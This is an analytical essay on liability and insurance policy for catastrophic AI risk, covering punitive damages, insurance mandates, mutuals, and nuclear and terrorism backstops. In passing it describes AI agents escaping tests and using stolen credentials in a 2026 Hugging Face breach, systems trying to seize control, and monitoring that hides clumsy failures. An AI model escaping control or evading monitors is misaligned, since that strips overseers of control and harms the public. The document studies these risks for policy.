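Even a statute has to satisfy the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), BMW had not told an Alabama doctor that it had repainted the car he bought as new. He lost $4,000, and the state's courts awarded him $2m in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court rejected the award as grossly excessive and told judges to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct.

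The court was stricter in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). An insurer had refused to settle a claim against one of its customers, and a Utah court had awarded him and his wife $1m in compensation and $145m in punitive damages. The justices threw out the larger sum and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Calandrillo calls the resulting limit of about ten to one arbitrary.

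The $8.5bn award is 170 times the $50m harm. If courts allowed only nine times the harm, the award would be $450m. With a 10% chance of paying it, the developer would expect to pay $45m a year, about 5% of the risk it creates. The comparison with civil penalties also weighs against the larger award, since California's SB 53 caps its penalties at $1m.

An older case, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), is more encouraging for Weil. The Supreme Court upheld $10m in punitive damages for a fraud that had cost the victim $19,000, partly because the scheme could have cost far more if it had succeeded. The main opinion quoted a state court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could award the owner $10 in compensation and thousands in punitive damages.

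But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who aren't part of the case. Potential harm counts only if the plaintiff could have suffered it. The clinical trial's participants could therefore ask a jury to consider what the system might have done to them. They could also cite the danger to everybody else as evidence of how badly the developer had behaved, but the jury couldn't punish the developer for that danger, which accounts for nearly all of Weil's $2bn.

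Weil replies that the court was worried partly about fair notice, which a statute announcing the rule in advance would give developers. This reply doesn't answer the objection in *Philip Morris*. A legislature might do better to create a civil penalty owed to the state, which wouldn't depend on one victim's loss. The constitutional ban on excessive fines would then apply, but the government could argue that the penalty was proportionate to the risk.

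### Juries and the chance of catastrophe

Weil expects each side to bring experts, and proposes that they use one set of model evaluations to estimate the chance that a system is capable of causing a particular catastrophe, and another to estimate the chance that it would do so if it could. If those chances were 5% and 2%, the combined chance would be 0.1%. Adding up the expected losses from each scenario gives a minimum for N, since the experts will have missed some scenarios.

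Disagreement between experts could change an award a hundredfold. In the $1tn example, an expert who put the yearly chance at 0.01% would support an award of $850m, while one who put it at 1% would support $85bn. Weil argues that errors in individual awards don't matter much if juries are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. That is true only if developers can pay the largest awards. If one jury in 100 awarded $850bn and the rest awarded nothing, the average award would be the correct $8.5bn, but a developer with $150bn would pay only $1.5bn on average.

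Hindsight may also bias jurors. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi's claim that hindsight makes juries bad at setting these awards. The usual concern is that jurors overestimate how likely an accident was because they know it happened, but after a near miss they could underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Weil would instruct them to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have when the developer trained or deployed the system, based on what the developer knew or should have known. A developer therefore couldn't lower the award by refusing to test its model.

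He adds that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. But a jury has to name a figure, while a regulator deciding whether to require a $10m precaution only needs to know whether its benefits exceed $10m.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such unpredictable awards would tell developers which risks to reduce, and suspects they would invest in lawyers instead. If $200m a year of legal work halved the victims' chance of winning an $8.5bn award, the developer would save $425m a year in punitive damages, as much as it would save by taking the $400m precaution. Courts would have to double the award to cancel the lawyers' effect, which would require knowing how much the lawyers had helped. Trout would prefer the government to charge developers a fee in advance.

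### Dangers that give no warning

Weil has conceded that some catastrophes may come without a near miss, and his proposal can't deter those. But he doesn't think a near miss has to happen for the proposal to work. If a statute sets the rule in advance, a developer that expects a near miss will take care to avoid it, and may never have to pay. He expects near misses from systems that try to seize control too early, and from some that pursue narrow or short-term goals without trying to avoid being caught later. The rule also requires a victim, so if engineers stop an escaping agent before it hurts anyone, nobody can sue, however close it came to causing a catastrophe.

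Developers could also make near misses rarer without making catastrophes less likely. For example, a $100m-a-year monitoring system might block the clumsy failures people would notice and reduce the chance of a near-miss suit from 10% to 1%. If juries still awarded $8.5bn, the system would save the developer $765m a year in expected punitive damages. Under the correct formula it would save nothing in punitive damages, because the award would rise to $85bn. This is a strength of Weil's approach, but it only works while the developer can pay the award. If the system reduced the chance to 0.1%, the developer couldn't pay the full award, and its expected payment would fall from $850m to at most $150m a year. That saving of at least $700m is more than it would get from the precaution that halves the risk of catastrophe.

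### Whether insurers could pay

California and New York don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, because the punishment is supposed to fall on the wrongdoer. Some other states allow it. Companies sometimes get around the bans with "puni-wrap" policies issued in Bermuda.

A ban on insuring punitive damages would leave a rich developer's incentives intact, since the developer would have to pay the $8.5bn itself. But Weil also relies on insurers to restrain developers that underestimate the danger. An insurer that covers only compensation for the $50m harm expects to pay $5m a year, so it will care about near misses but very little about catastrophes. If it also covered the punitive award, it would expect to pay $855m a year and would have a strong reason to investigate both. A statute that created these damages could let insurers cover them. Finding a willing insurer would be harder, since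 Trout expects that insurers won't offer AI developers much more than $500m of catastrophe cover.

### Applying the rule to the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face looks like the kind of incident Weil had in mind, but no victim has yet sued for its loss. Under current California law, a victim seeking punitive damages would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have been responsible for the misconduct or approved it. OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times would help the victim's case if senior managers knew about earlier escapes and let the tests continue without better safeguards. If reports of those escapes never reached senior managers, the claim for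 punitive damages would probably fail.

Under Weil's rule, the court would assess risk rather than malice. It would have to estimate how likely the tests were to cause a catastrophe whose damages could not be collected, based on what OpenAI knew or should have known when it began them. It would also have to estimate how likely the tests were to lead to a successful lawsuit. Frequent escapes could raise both estimates, and a higher chance of a lawsuit would reduce the award in any one case. The court would also have to decide whether the precautions that would have prevented this breach would make a catastrophe less likely. A test environment with no route to the internet probably would, but a filter that blocked only this method of attack might not.

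Suppose Hugging Face proved a $20m loss, OpenAI could pay up to $60bn, and the tests had a 10% chance of leading to a successful suit. If the tests also had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $1tn of damage, the punitive award would be $94m. That is less than five times the loss, so the ratio alone might not make the award unconstitutional. If the chance of that damage were one in 1,000, the award would be $9.4bn, or 470 times the loss. No one has published an estimate of that chance that would let a jury choose between the two figures.

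Hanson's rule would require fewer numbers, but the parties could still dispute how many of his conditions were met. A jury might count three, because OpenAI's agents had a wide range of abilities, acted on their own and used stolen credentials. With M at $10m and F at 2, a $20m loss would then cost OpenAI $240m. If the jury also found negligent monitoring and intentional deception, OpenAI would owe $960m.

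## Requiring developers to carry insurance

Punitive damages lose their effect once an award exceeds what a developer owns. Compulsory insurance could increase the amount at stake by adding an insurer's money to the developer's own. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, recommended such a mandate for some uses of AI and compared it to the cover that drivers have to carry. (Three of the seven authors worked for the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or its research lab.)

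### Why a developer won't buy enough cover

Suppose a startup with $1bn in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $3bn of harm. Without insurance, a disaster would take the startup's $1bn, and the victims would never recover the other $2bn. A $2bn policy would cost at least $20m a year. After a disaster, the insurer would pay $2bn, but the victims would still take the startup's $1bn, so the policy would not have protected any of the startup's own money. Cover for the full $3bn would protect that money, but the startup would pay $30m a year to avoid an expected loss of $10m a year.

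A mandate makes the startup buy the policy anyway. If A is a developer's assets, K the policy limit and L the loss, victims can now collect up to A + K instead of A. A precaution that lowers the chance of the disaster from p₀ to p₁ saves the developer and its insurer, between them,

(p₀ − p₁) · min(L, A + K)

Say a $10m precaution would halve the startup's 1% chance of disaster, preventing $15m of expected harm a year. Without insurance, the precaution saves the startup only $5m. If the startup has a $2bn policy and the insurer lowers the premium to reflect the precaution, it saves another $10m, so it buys the precaution.

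The same policy does much less about a $1tn loss. The table again uses the example of a $400m precaution that halves a 0.1% yearly chance of such a loss.

| Developer's assets | Most that victims can collect, without and with a $2bn policy | Share of a $1tn loss, with the policy | Yearly saving from the precaution, without and with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $1bn; $3bn | 0.3% | $0.5m; $1.5m |
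| $150bn | $150bn; $152bn | 15.2% | $75m; $76m |

Neither developer would spend $400m. A $2bn mandate can therefore correct the incentives of a small developer that might cause a few billion dollars of harm, but the largest developers could already pay that much. The mandate would make them more careful only if the insurer judged the danger better than their managers did, or required them to take precautions they would otherwise have skipped.

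### Trout's two designs

Trout compares a mandate that he expects to achieve almost nothing with one that he thinks could work.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small, frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100m | $2bn or more |
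| Exclusions | Insurers can write many | None for attacks with biological or similar weapons, failures of critical infrastructure, or widespread failures of AI agents |
| Captives owned by one developer | Allowed | Banned |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | A high rating, such as an A from the agency AM Best |
| Likely insurers | Several competing companies | One specialist for the whole industry |

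Insurers would have little trouble supplying the coverage required by the broad mandate. They would compete for a new market and its claims data, which would push prices down, and insurers with weak finances might undercut the rest. Most would wait to learn the size of the risk from claims. They would also exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. Even where the law didn't, a $100m limit would give them little reason to study catastrophes. One person in the industry told Trout that an insurer might at best set up a working group, and at worst add the job to someone's "already crowded desk".

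Under the narrow mandate, an insurer would risk $2bn on each of a few customers, so Trout expects it to study how a disaster might happen before offering cover. The insurer would also worry less about making its customers so safe that they drop their cover, because the mandate would require them to keep it.

Lawmakers would have to define the named catastrophes. They could borrow the definition in the Future of Life Institute's model bill on strict liability, which covers at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1bn of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. They would also have to specify whether the coverage limit includes legal costs. Some liability policies include them, in which case $300m spent on lawyers would leave $1.7bn of a $2bn policy for victims.

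### Why captives matter

If a developer met the mandate with its own captive insurer, it would only be moving money within its group, so victims could collect no more than before. Trout adds that a captive can't correct its parent's overconfidence or slow a race its parent wants to win. A captive also has less reason to protect its credit rating, since it isn't trying to attract other customers.

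Captives would also divide the industry, because the richest developers would use them to insure themselves while smaller rivals would have to seek cover that insurers might not sell. Trout wants to ban captives partly to protect competition. A softer rule would count a captive's policy toward the insurance requirement only to the extent that outside reinsurers backed it, but those reinsurers would probably be as reluctant as other insurers to cover AI catastrophes.

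### A mutual or a compulsory pool

Trout expects ordinary insurers to offer a developer little more than $500m of catastrophe cover. A $2bn requirement that ruled out captive insurers would therefore force developers to find another source of cover or stop work. Trout calls a complete halt a "pyrrhic victory" and suggests that governments offer developers a choice.

Developers could form a mutual, an insurer they would own together. If they couldn't agree on one, the government would make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool that insurance regulators authorize when the normal market fails. Trout prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and spend more on preventing accidents. He expects the pool to charge much more than the mutual and do less about safety, though it would still do more about safety than any other kind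 of insurer.

Suppose five developers each put $400m into a mutual. If one of them caused a $2bn disaster, the other four would lose $1.6bn between them, so each would have a reason to check on its rivals. They could also lend the mutual engineers who know more about frontier models than an outside insurer's staff would. And a mutual could pay for research that no member would fund alone. In the earlier example, a $50m testing method would save each of five developers $20m in damages. A mutual covering all five would save $100m.

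Trout and colleagues also favor a mutual, and don't expect traditional insurers to supply most of the money. They model it on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which US nuclear operators own. But that mutual mainly covers damage to members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns, while American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, covers harm to the public. Nuclear operators also seldom competed for the same customers, so they lost little by sharing what they knew, but an AI developer might refuse to show an unreleased model to engineers who could soon return to a rival company.

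Members might also agree to go easy on each other. All of them would benefit from lower premiums and undemanding inspections as long as no disaster happened, and if they were all overconfident, the mutual could be too. Outside reinsurers would provide some check because they would be risking their own money on the mutual's judgment. A compulsory pool of insurers would be more independent of developers, but if the government held premiums down to help developers, the insurers would try to recover their losses from other customers.

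### Insurers as verifiers

In his July 2026 essay, Weil argues that insurers should do the job that the FRONTIER Act gives to independent verification organizations. An insurer has to pay claims if it approves a dangerous model, and it loses the customer if it is too cautious and charges too much. Because its money stays at risk throughout the policy, the insurer has a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to demand fixes when it finds a problem.

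The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and treated customers properly, as it does for other insurance. Weil thinks officials could do this without judging which models were safe. Unlike some certification schemes, his proposal would give developers no immunity from lawsuits.

Weil argues, against skeptics, that insurers could price such a new danger. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to take the risk, he says, and he points out that insurers covered satellite launches before any launch had produced a claim. Insurers would charge more for a model they couldn't evaluate, which Weil compares to a tax on opacity, and a developer could reduce that charge by letting them test the model.

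He also doesn't think AI changes too quickly for insurance. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company, and a major change, such as releasing a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment. Workers' compensation insurers already base premiums on an estimated payroll and correct them at the end of the year. Open-weight models would still be awkward to insure this way, because a developer can't recall them. The Future of Life Institute's bill would hold developers liable for five years after such a release. An insurer that discovered a danger in the second year could refuse to renew the policy, even though people would still be using the model. The mandate would therefore need to require developers to buy all five years of cover before the release.

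Weil concedes that the premium won't reflect the most extreme catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance each year of causing $1tn of harm, an expected loss of $100m a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $2bn expects to pay only $200,000 of that. If the chance rose to 0.1%, society's expected loss would rise by $900m a year and the insurer's by $1.8m. With so little at stake, the insurer would have no financial reason to pay for a thorough investigation.

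Weil proposes to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and to hold them liable for false ones. Insurers already have to file their prices and policy wording with state regulators. Disclosure would let the government and rival experts challenge an assessment before a disaster. Liability would be harder to apply, since Weil doesn't say what would make an assessment false. If an insurer put the chance of a disaster at 0.01%, the disaster happening wouldn't prove the estimate wrong. A court could more easily punish an insurer that hid a bad test result. But the court would have to act before the catastrophe, because an insurer that couldn't pay for $1tn of harm couldn't pay damages for misjudging the risk either.

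Weil also replies that precautions against insurable losses, such as better security against theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring, reduce extreme risks too. He says the Hugging Face breach involved the same failures that a much worse disaster would. This is plausible for containment, but an insurer would still prefer a cheap filter that stopped most claims to an expensive environment that also prevented catastrophes, for the same reason a developer would.

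### When nobody will sell the cover

If developers can't operate without insurance, an insurer that refuses to cover them can shut them down. Insurers have this power over oil tankers because nearly all major oil terminals require ships to have liability cover, according to CSIS. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost access to that cover, they couldn't unload, and Iran's exports collapsed.

Weil wouldn't mind if a high premium forced a company to slow down, because that would mean its plans were too risky to be worthwhile. That is right only if the premium reflects the risk. Insurers might refuse $2bn of cover because they had too little capital, or because they couldn't tell whether the chance of a disaster was 0.01% or 1%. A refusal for those reasons would stop careful developers as well as careless ones. Lawmakers could start by requiring $500m of cover and raise the amount as a mutual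 insurer built up capital, but until then the requirement would be too small to matter to the richest companies.

The largest developers could afford the premium. Insurers suggested to Trout that premiums for smaller policies might be as high as 10% of the limit. At that rate, $2bn of cover would cost $200m a year. Anthropic took in that much in a little over a day in the third quarter of 2026. The startup with $1bn would spend a fifth of its assets on the premium each year. Trout would limit the mandate to frontier developers, and suggests that if it also applied to smaller ones, the required cover could depend on how much they do. But a small company that adapts a powerful open-weight model may be the least able to pay for an accident, as the smallest oil producers in Texas were before the state required bonds.

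Lawmakers could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. A developer that had to hold $3bn would bear all of a $3bn loss, and its incentive to take precautions wouldn't depend on an insurer noticing them. But the startup would have to raise another $2bn or shut down. Trout reports that economists disagree about which requirement works better. Asset requirements may be more effective when precautions mainly make an accident less likely, and insurance requirements when precautions mainly limit the damage.

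### Careless customers and false reassurance

Compulsory insurance could make a rich developer less careful about accidents it can pay for. If a developer with $150bn has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2bn accident, halving that chance saves it an expected $10m a year. If it has a $2bn policy whose premium doesn't vary with risk, it saves nothing. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* suggests that the developer pay the first part of any loss from a new model release, then perhaps 10–20% of the rest. If it paid the first $200m and 20% of the remainder, a $2bn accident would cost it $560m, and halving the chance would save it an expected $2.8m a year. The rest of the incentive would have to come from a premium that falls as the risk falls.

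The memo proposes suspending the percentage share for the first two or three days after a developer detects a problem, so that concern about cost doesn't delay an emergency shutdown. It would also let insurers require collateral from developers with few assets, because victims could otherwise lose part of their compensation if the developer went bankrupt.

An insurer that couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones would overcharge the careful ones, as investors in compulsory catastrophe bonds would. Both kinds of developer could then advertise that they had passed an insurer's assessment, but passing would be evidence of safety only if the insurer had examined them closely. Weil proposes publishing the insurer's assessment, which would at least show customers which dangers the insurer had studied.

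### Whether insurers would weaken the law

Insurers that have to pay for AI accidents may lobby legislatures and courts to limit developers' liability. Trout gives three reasons not to worry too much about this. Lawyers for victims also have influence in the profession, courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and a study found little evidence that insurers had much influence on the big changes to US tort law in the 1970s and 1980s. The first reason comes from a 1963 article, and nobody has tested any of the three on an industry whose members own their insurer. Such a mutual would give rival developers a shared budget and interest in weaker liability rules.

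Insurance may also lead to more lawsuits. The memo warns that victims and their lawyers look for defendants who can pay, so a mandate could encourage weak claims as well as good ones. Good claims that would otherwise go unfiled would raise s, the chance that a suit succeeds, and help make developers bear the cost of the harm they cause.

Trout takes more seriously the risk that governments will leave AI safety to insurers and never develop their own expertise. He points out that private and public rules can support each other, as when car insurers lobbied for airbags. Under Weil's proposal, governments would need that expertise anyway. He recommends using insurers partly because officials know too little to judge AI models, but he would rely on public oversight for the dangers that premiums don't reflect. Someone in government would have to understand those dangers well enough to notice when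 an insurer had missed one.

### What legislatures have done

By December 2026, no law in the United States or the EU appeared to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. State legislatures consider hundreds of AI bills a year, so a little-noticed proposal may exist. In 2020, the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with liability for deaths and injuries capped at €2m per incident. The Commission left the insurance requirement out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022.

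Weil says Congress would have to amend the FRONTIER Act to connect verification to insurance. The Future of Life Institute's summary of its model bill doesn't list insurance among the key provisions.

Politicians showed more interest in liability itself that autumn. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, a draft that would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic AI risks (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026). A week later, Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which could lead to conflicts over who pays. Easier lawsuits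 would increase what a rich developer expects to pay, but the startup with $1bn could still lose no more than $1bn.

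## Government backstops and shared liability

When a catastrophe costs more than the company responsible and its insurers can pay, any further compensation has to come from other companies in the industry or from taxpayers. A government backstop is a promise to pay losses above what private parties cover. US laws on nuclear accidents and terrorism draw on both industry and taxpayer money, and several proposals for AI copy parts of these laws.

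### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

In the 1950s, electricity companies and reactor makers were unwilling to build nuclear plants if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers wouldn't sell them enough coverage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit what the companies could owe and to settle in advance who would pay the victims.

The owner of each nuclear site buys $500m of liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, which explains that the $500m has to last for the site's lifetime. The premium for an average site is about $1.5m a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.3% of the limit, but insurers suggested to Trout that they might charge AI developers 6–10% of the limit.

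If an accident does more than $500m of damage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the Price-Anderson scheme split the excess equally. They pay nothing into this layer until an accident happens. Each reactor's share can reach about $158m, or $166m with a 5% surcharge, but its owner pays at most $24.7m of it a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total available at about $16.3bn, which is also the cap on the industry's liability. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for any damage above that, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

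| | $5bn accident | $50bn accident |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the site's insurance | $500m | $500m |
| Paid by the owners of all 95 reactors | $4.5bn | $15.8bn |
| Share for each reactor | $47m | $166m |
| Time needed at the yearly limit | About two years | Six to seven years |
| Left for Congress to consider | Nothing | $33.7bn |

Victims of the $50bn accident could count on recovering only about a third of their losses. The 2011 Fukushima disaster did more than $90bn of damage to the Japanese public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. Three reactors released radiation, and liability for a similar accident in the US would be capped at $47.8bn.

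In exchange for the cap, reactor owners give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The owner also has to pay if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident.

No US nuclear accident has yet cost more than the site's own insurance covered. The most expensive was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The plant had $140m of cover, and insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses, later compensated more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and settled a class action over residents' economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

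The shared layer compensates victims but does little to make any one owner careful. A company with one reactor would pay $166m, or 0.3% of the damage, after causing a $50bn accident, and the owner of a reactor a thousand miles away would pay the same. The company has other reasons to be careful, since it would also lose its reactor and federal inspectors can shut down a dangerous plant.

### What the cap is worth to the industry

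Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy that protects nuclear companies from the full cost of a major accident. Supporters reply that ordinary lawsuits might pay victims less, or pay them later. For a company with one reactor and $20bn in assets, the cap lowers the maximum loss from public claims, beyond what its insurer pays, from $20bn to $166m.

Economists disagree about how much this subsidy is worth. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) estimated it at about $22m a year for each reactor under the rules that Congress adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation and got about $2.3m. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 figure was about $600,000. For 95 reactors, these estimates range from $57m to $2.1bn a year, ignoring inflation. They vary so much because nobody sells this much cover, so economists have to work out its price from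 the much smaller policies available.

Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts get more government help. They don't contribute to the shared layer, and their liability is capped at $560m. A planned design with six small reactors would need at most $74m of insurance, and the federal government would pay the other $486m. A similar exemption for small AI developers would favor the companies least able to pay for an accident.

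The government once insured large reactors too, until the owners' shared layer replaced its coverage. It based its fee on a reactor's maximum power, so, as Trout points out, an owner that ran its plant more safely paid the same. Trout and colleagues report that the nuclear scheme has made the government a modest profit. But no accident ever reached the government's layer, so the profit doesn't show whether the fee was high enough.

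### Terrorism insurance after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers and reinsurers stopped selling terrorism cover, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Major construction projects halted because banks often require borrowers to insure their buildings. Airlines also had to ground planes. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks cost the economy about $150bn in 2026 dollars, including $56bn in lives and property directly lost. Most of the rest came from frightened consumers changing their behavior, and the loss of insurance made the damage worse.

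Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. The Treasury pays part of the claims if it certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses for the year exceed $200m. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it collected the year before on the types of policy the act covers. The Treasury then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses. Once total losses reach $100bn in a year, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more.

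Suppose an attack causes $5bn of losses, all covered by one insurer that collected $10bn in relevant premiums the year before. The insurer pays the first $2bn and 20% of the other $3bn, a total of $2.6bn, and the Treasury pays $2.4bn. If an attack caused $50bn of losses, all covered by a group of insurers with $100bn in premiums, the insurers would pay $26bn and the Treasury $24bn.

The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance for its terrorism backstop. After an attack, it must recover 140% of what it paid, up to a threshold that changes each year, by adding a surcharge to commercial policies across the country. It can choose whether to recover the rest. Businesses that face little risk of terrorism could therefore help pay for an attack elsewhere.

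The act expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it for seven years, and the bill's sponsor, Mike Flood, said that nobody had ever made a claim under the act (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*). The Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two versions set different thresholds, which Congress still had to reconcile (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

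This program might already cover some AI disasters. If terrorists used a model to attack a power grid, the Treasury could certify the attack as terrorism. But the act covers only attacks meant to coerce the public or the government, so it wouldn't apply if a developer's agents escaped from a test and did the same damage by accident. The program also reimburses insurers only for claims they owe, and an insurer that excludes all losses from generative AI can exclude those that terrorists cause as well.

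### Evidence that backstops make people careless

Trout cites a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky that compared the American terrorism insurance program with those of other rich countries and found evidence of moral hazard among US insurers. An insurer that gets free protection has less reason to avoid covering too many buildings in one city. Property owners may respond differently. Research on flood insurance suggests that people who buy it often take more precautions than those who don't, probably because cautious people do both.

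The British government charges for its terrorism insurance backstop. Insurers set up a mutual called Pool Re in 1993, after an IRA bombing campaign, and pay it to reinsure them. Pool Re pays the Treasury for a guarantee that covers claims its own funds can't. Taxpayers therefore receive something for the risk they take, but a charge makes insurers or property owners more careful only if it varies with what they do.

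The comparison with terrorism is also limited because landlords can install barriers but have little influence over whether terrorists attack. Cheap insurance for landlords therefore probably doesn't cause many attacks. AI developers decide which models to train and how to contain them, so a free backstop would subsidize the people who control the danger.

Governments can create moral hazard even without promising help. Trout argues that they can't credibly refuse to help disaster victims or rescue a critical industry, so companies may expect a bailout and take less care, a problem economists call charity hazard.

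In the earlier example, shareholders of a developer worth $1.75tn would pay $400m for a precaution that saved them $875m a year in expected losses. If they thought there was a 60% chance that the government would rescue the company and preserve its share price, the precaution would be worth only $350m to them, and they wouldn't pay for it. A government could avoid this by compensating victims and letting shareholders lose their money. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company.

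Investors have some reason to expect government help for AI companies. Trout and colleagues note that AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns after ChatGPT's release, so their collapse would hurt many people's savings. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to end up as AI's insurer of last resort. That November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for loans to buy chips, then said the word had muddied her point.

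David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, answered that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other developers would replace any that failed. Altman said that OpenAI should fail if it made bad decisions, and that he didn't want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies. He said his comment to Cowen had been about AI-assisted cyberattacks so large that only a government could deal with them. Sacks was talking about a company that runs out of money, so his answer is little guide to what a president would do if an AI system shut down the power grid and the developer couldn't pay for the damage.

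### Capped liability for AI developers

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes copying three features of nuclear law for "critical AI occurrences", which are events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A developer's liability for these events would be strict, exclusive (victims could sue only the developer), and capped. Developers would also have to buy insurance to cover this liability.

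Tran warns that people may dispute which AI incidents such a scheme covers. Legislators could set a threshold, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage, but it is harder to define which incidents "easily could have" caused a catastrophe. Hugging Face would argue that the July 2026 breach met that test, and OpenAI would probably disagree.

Exclusive liability would make lawsuits simpler and insurance cheaper, because insurers wouldn't face claims against the developer, its suppliers and its customers over the same accident. But an electricity company that connected a model to the grid without safeguards would owe the public nothing. The developer could recover what it paid victims only if a contract required the company to reimburse it, and even then, few customers could pay for a catastrophe.

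Trout argues that the liability cap would take little from victims, because a company's assets already limit what victims can collect. He would set the cap well above what developers could pay and use insurance to cover the difference. He also doubts that a cap much higher than $200bn would make developers more careful, since he expects them to run out of useful precautions and scale back their activity instead.

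Both arguments have weakened since 2024. Alphabet has more than $400bn, so a $200bn cap would halve what its victims could collect and give the company a subsidy. A smaller developer would need insurance to reach the cap, but Trout later found that insurers might offer about $500m, 1/400 of the cap. There may also be precautions the developer hasn't taken. The earlier example was a $400m precaution that halves a 0.1% chance of a $1tn disaster. With a $200bn cap, that precaution would save the developer at most $100m a year, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

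This proposal would compensate victims better than current law if the developer was small or the victims couldn't prove negligence. The cap could make the richest developers less careful about the worst disasters.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a frontier developer can't pay for all the harm it caused, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. The proposal is based on US state funds that collect money from surviving insurers to pay the claims of a failed insurer's customers. A formula would set each developer's share according to how risky it was, using measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

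Suppose developer A causes $400bn of damage but has only $150bn to pay for it. Developers B, C, D and E must pay the other $250bn. The formula sets each one's portion by averaging its share of the four developers' combined computing power and its share of their combined AI revenue.

| Developer | Share of computing power | Share of AI revenue | Average | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50% | 30% | 40% | $100bn |
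| C | 20% | 40% | 30% | $75bn |
| D | 20% | 20% | 20% | $50bn |
| E | 10% | 10% | 10% | $25bn |

If all four can pay, the victims are now fully compensated. If E has only $10bn, legislators must decide whether the other three owe the missing $15bn or the victims go without it. A larger disaster could bankrupt the whole industry. By the earlier estimate, the five leading developers together have a little less than $1tn available, and an AI catastrophe would probably make it harder for all of them to raise more.

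Friedman expects developers to watch each other because each would pay for the others' mistakes. If A has a 0.1% chance each year of causing this disaster, halving it would save B an expected $50m a year and A's four rivals, including B, $125m in total. Together, they would have reason to give A a safety tool that halved the risk and cost $60m a year, even if B wouldn't pay for it alone. He suggests developers could also agree on safety practices and outside audits, with an antitrust exemption if necessary.

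But developer A could refuse the tool or the audit, and it might suspect that its rivals were exaggerating safety problems to slow it down. Friedman's rule would make developer B pay for A's disaster without giving B any right to inspect A's models, whereas a mutual insurer can expel a careless member.

Nuclear operators have shown that companies can come to care about their competitors' safety. After Three Mile Island, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. Trout describes a case in which a company ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. It's less clear that operators created the institute because they shared liability. Congress had created the owners' shared layer of liability coverage in 1975, four years before the accident, although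 each reactor's share was then only $5m. The operators also feared that another accident would turn the public and regulators against all of them.

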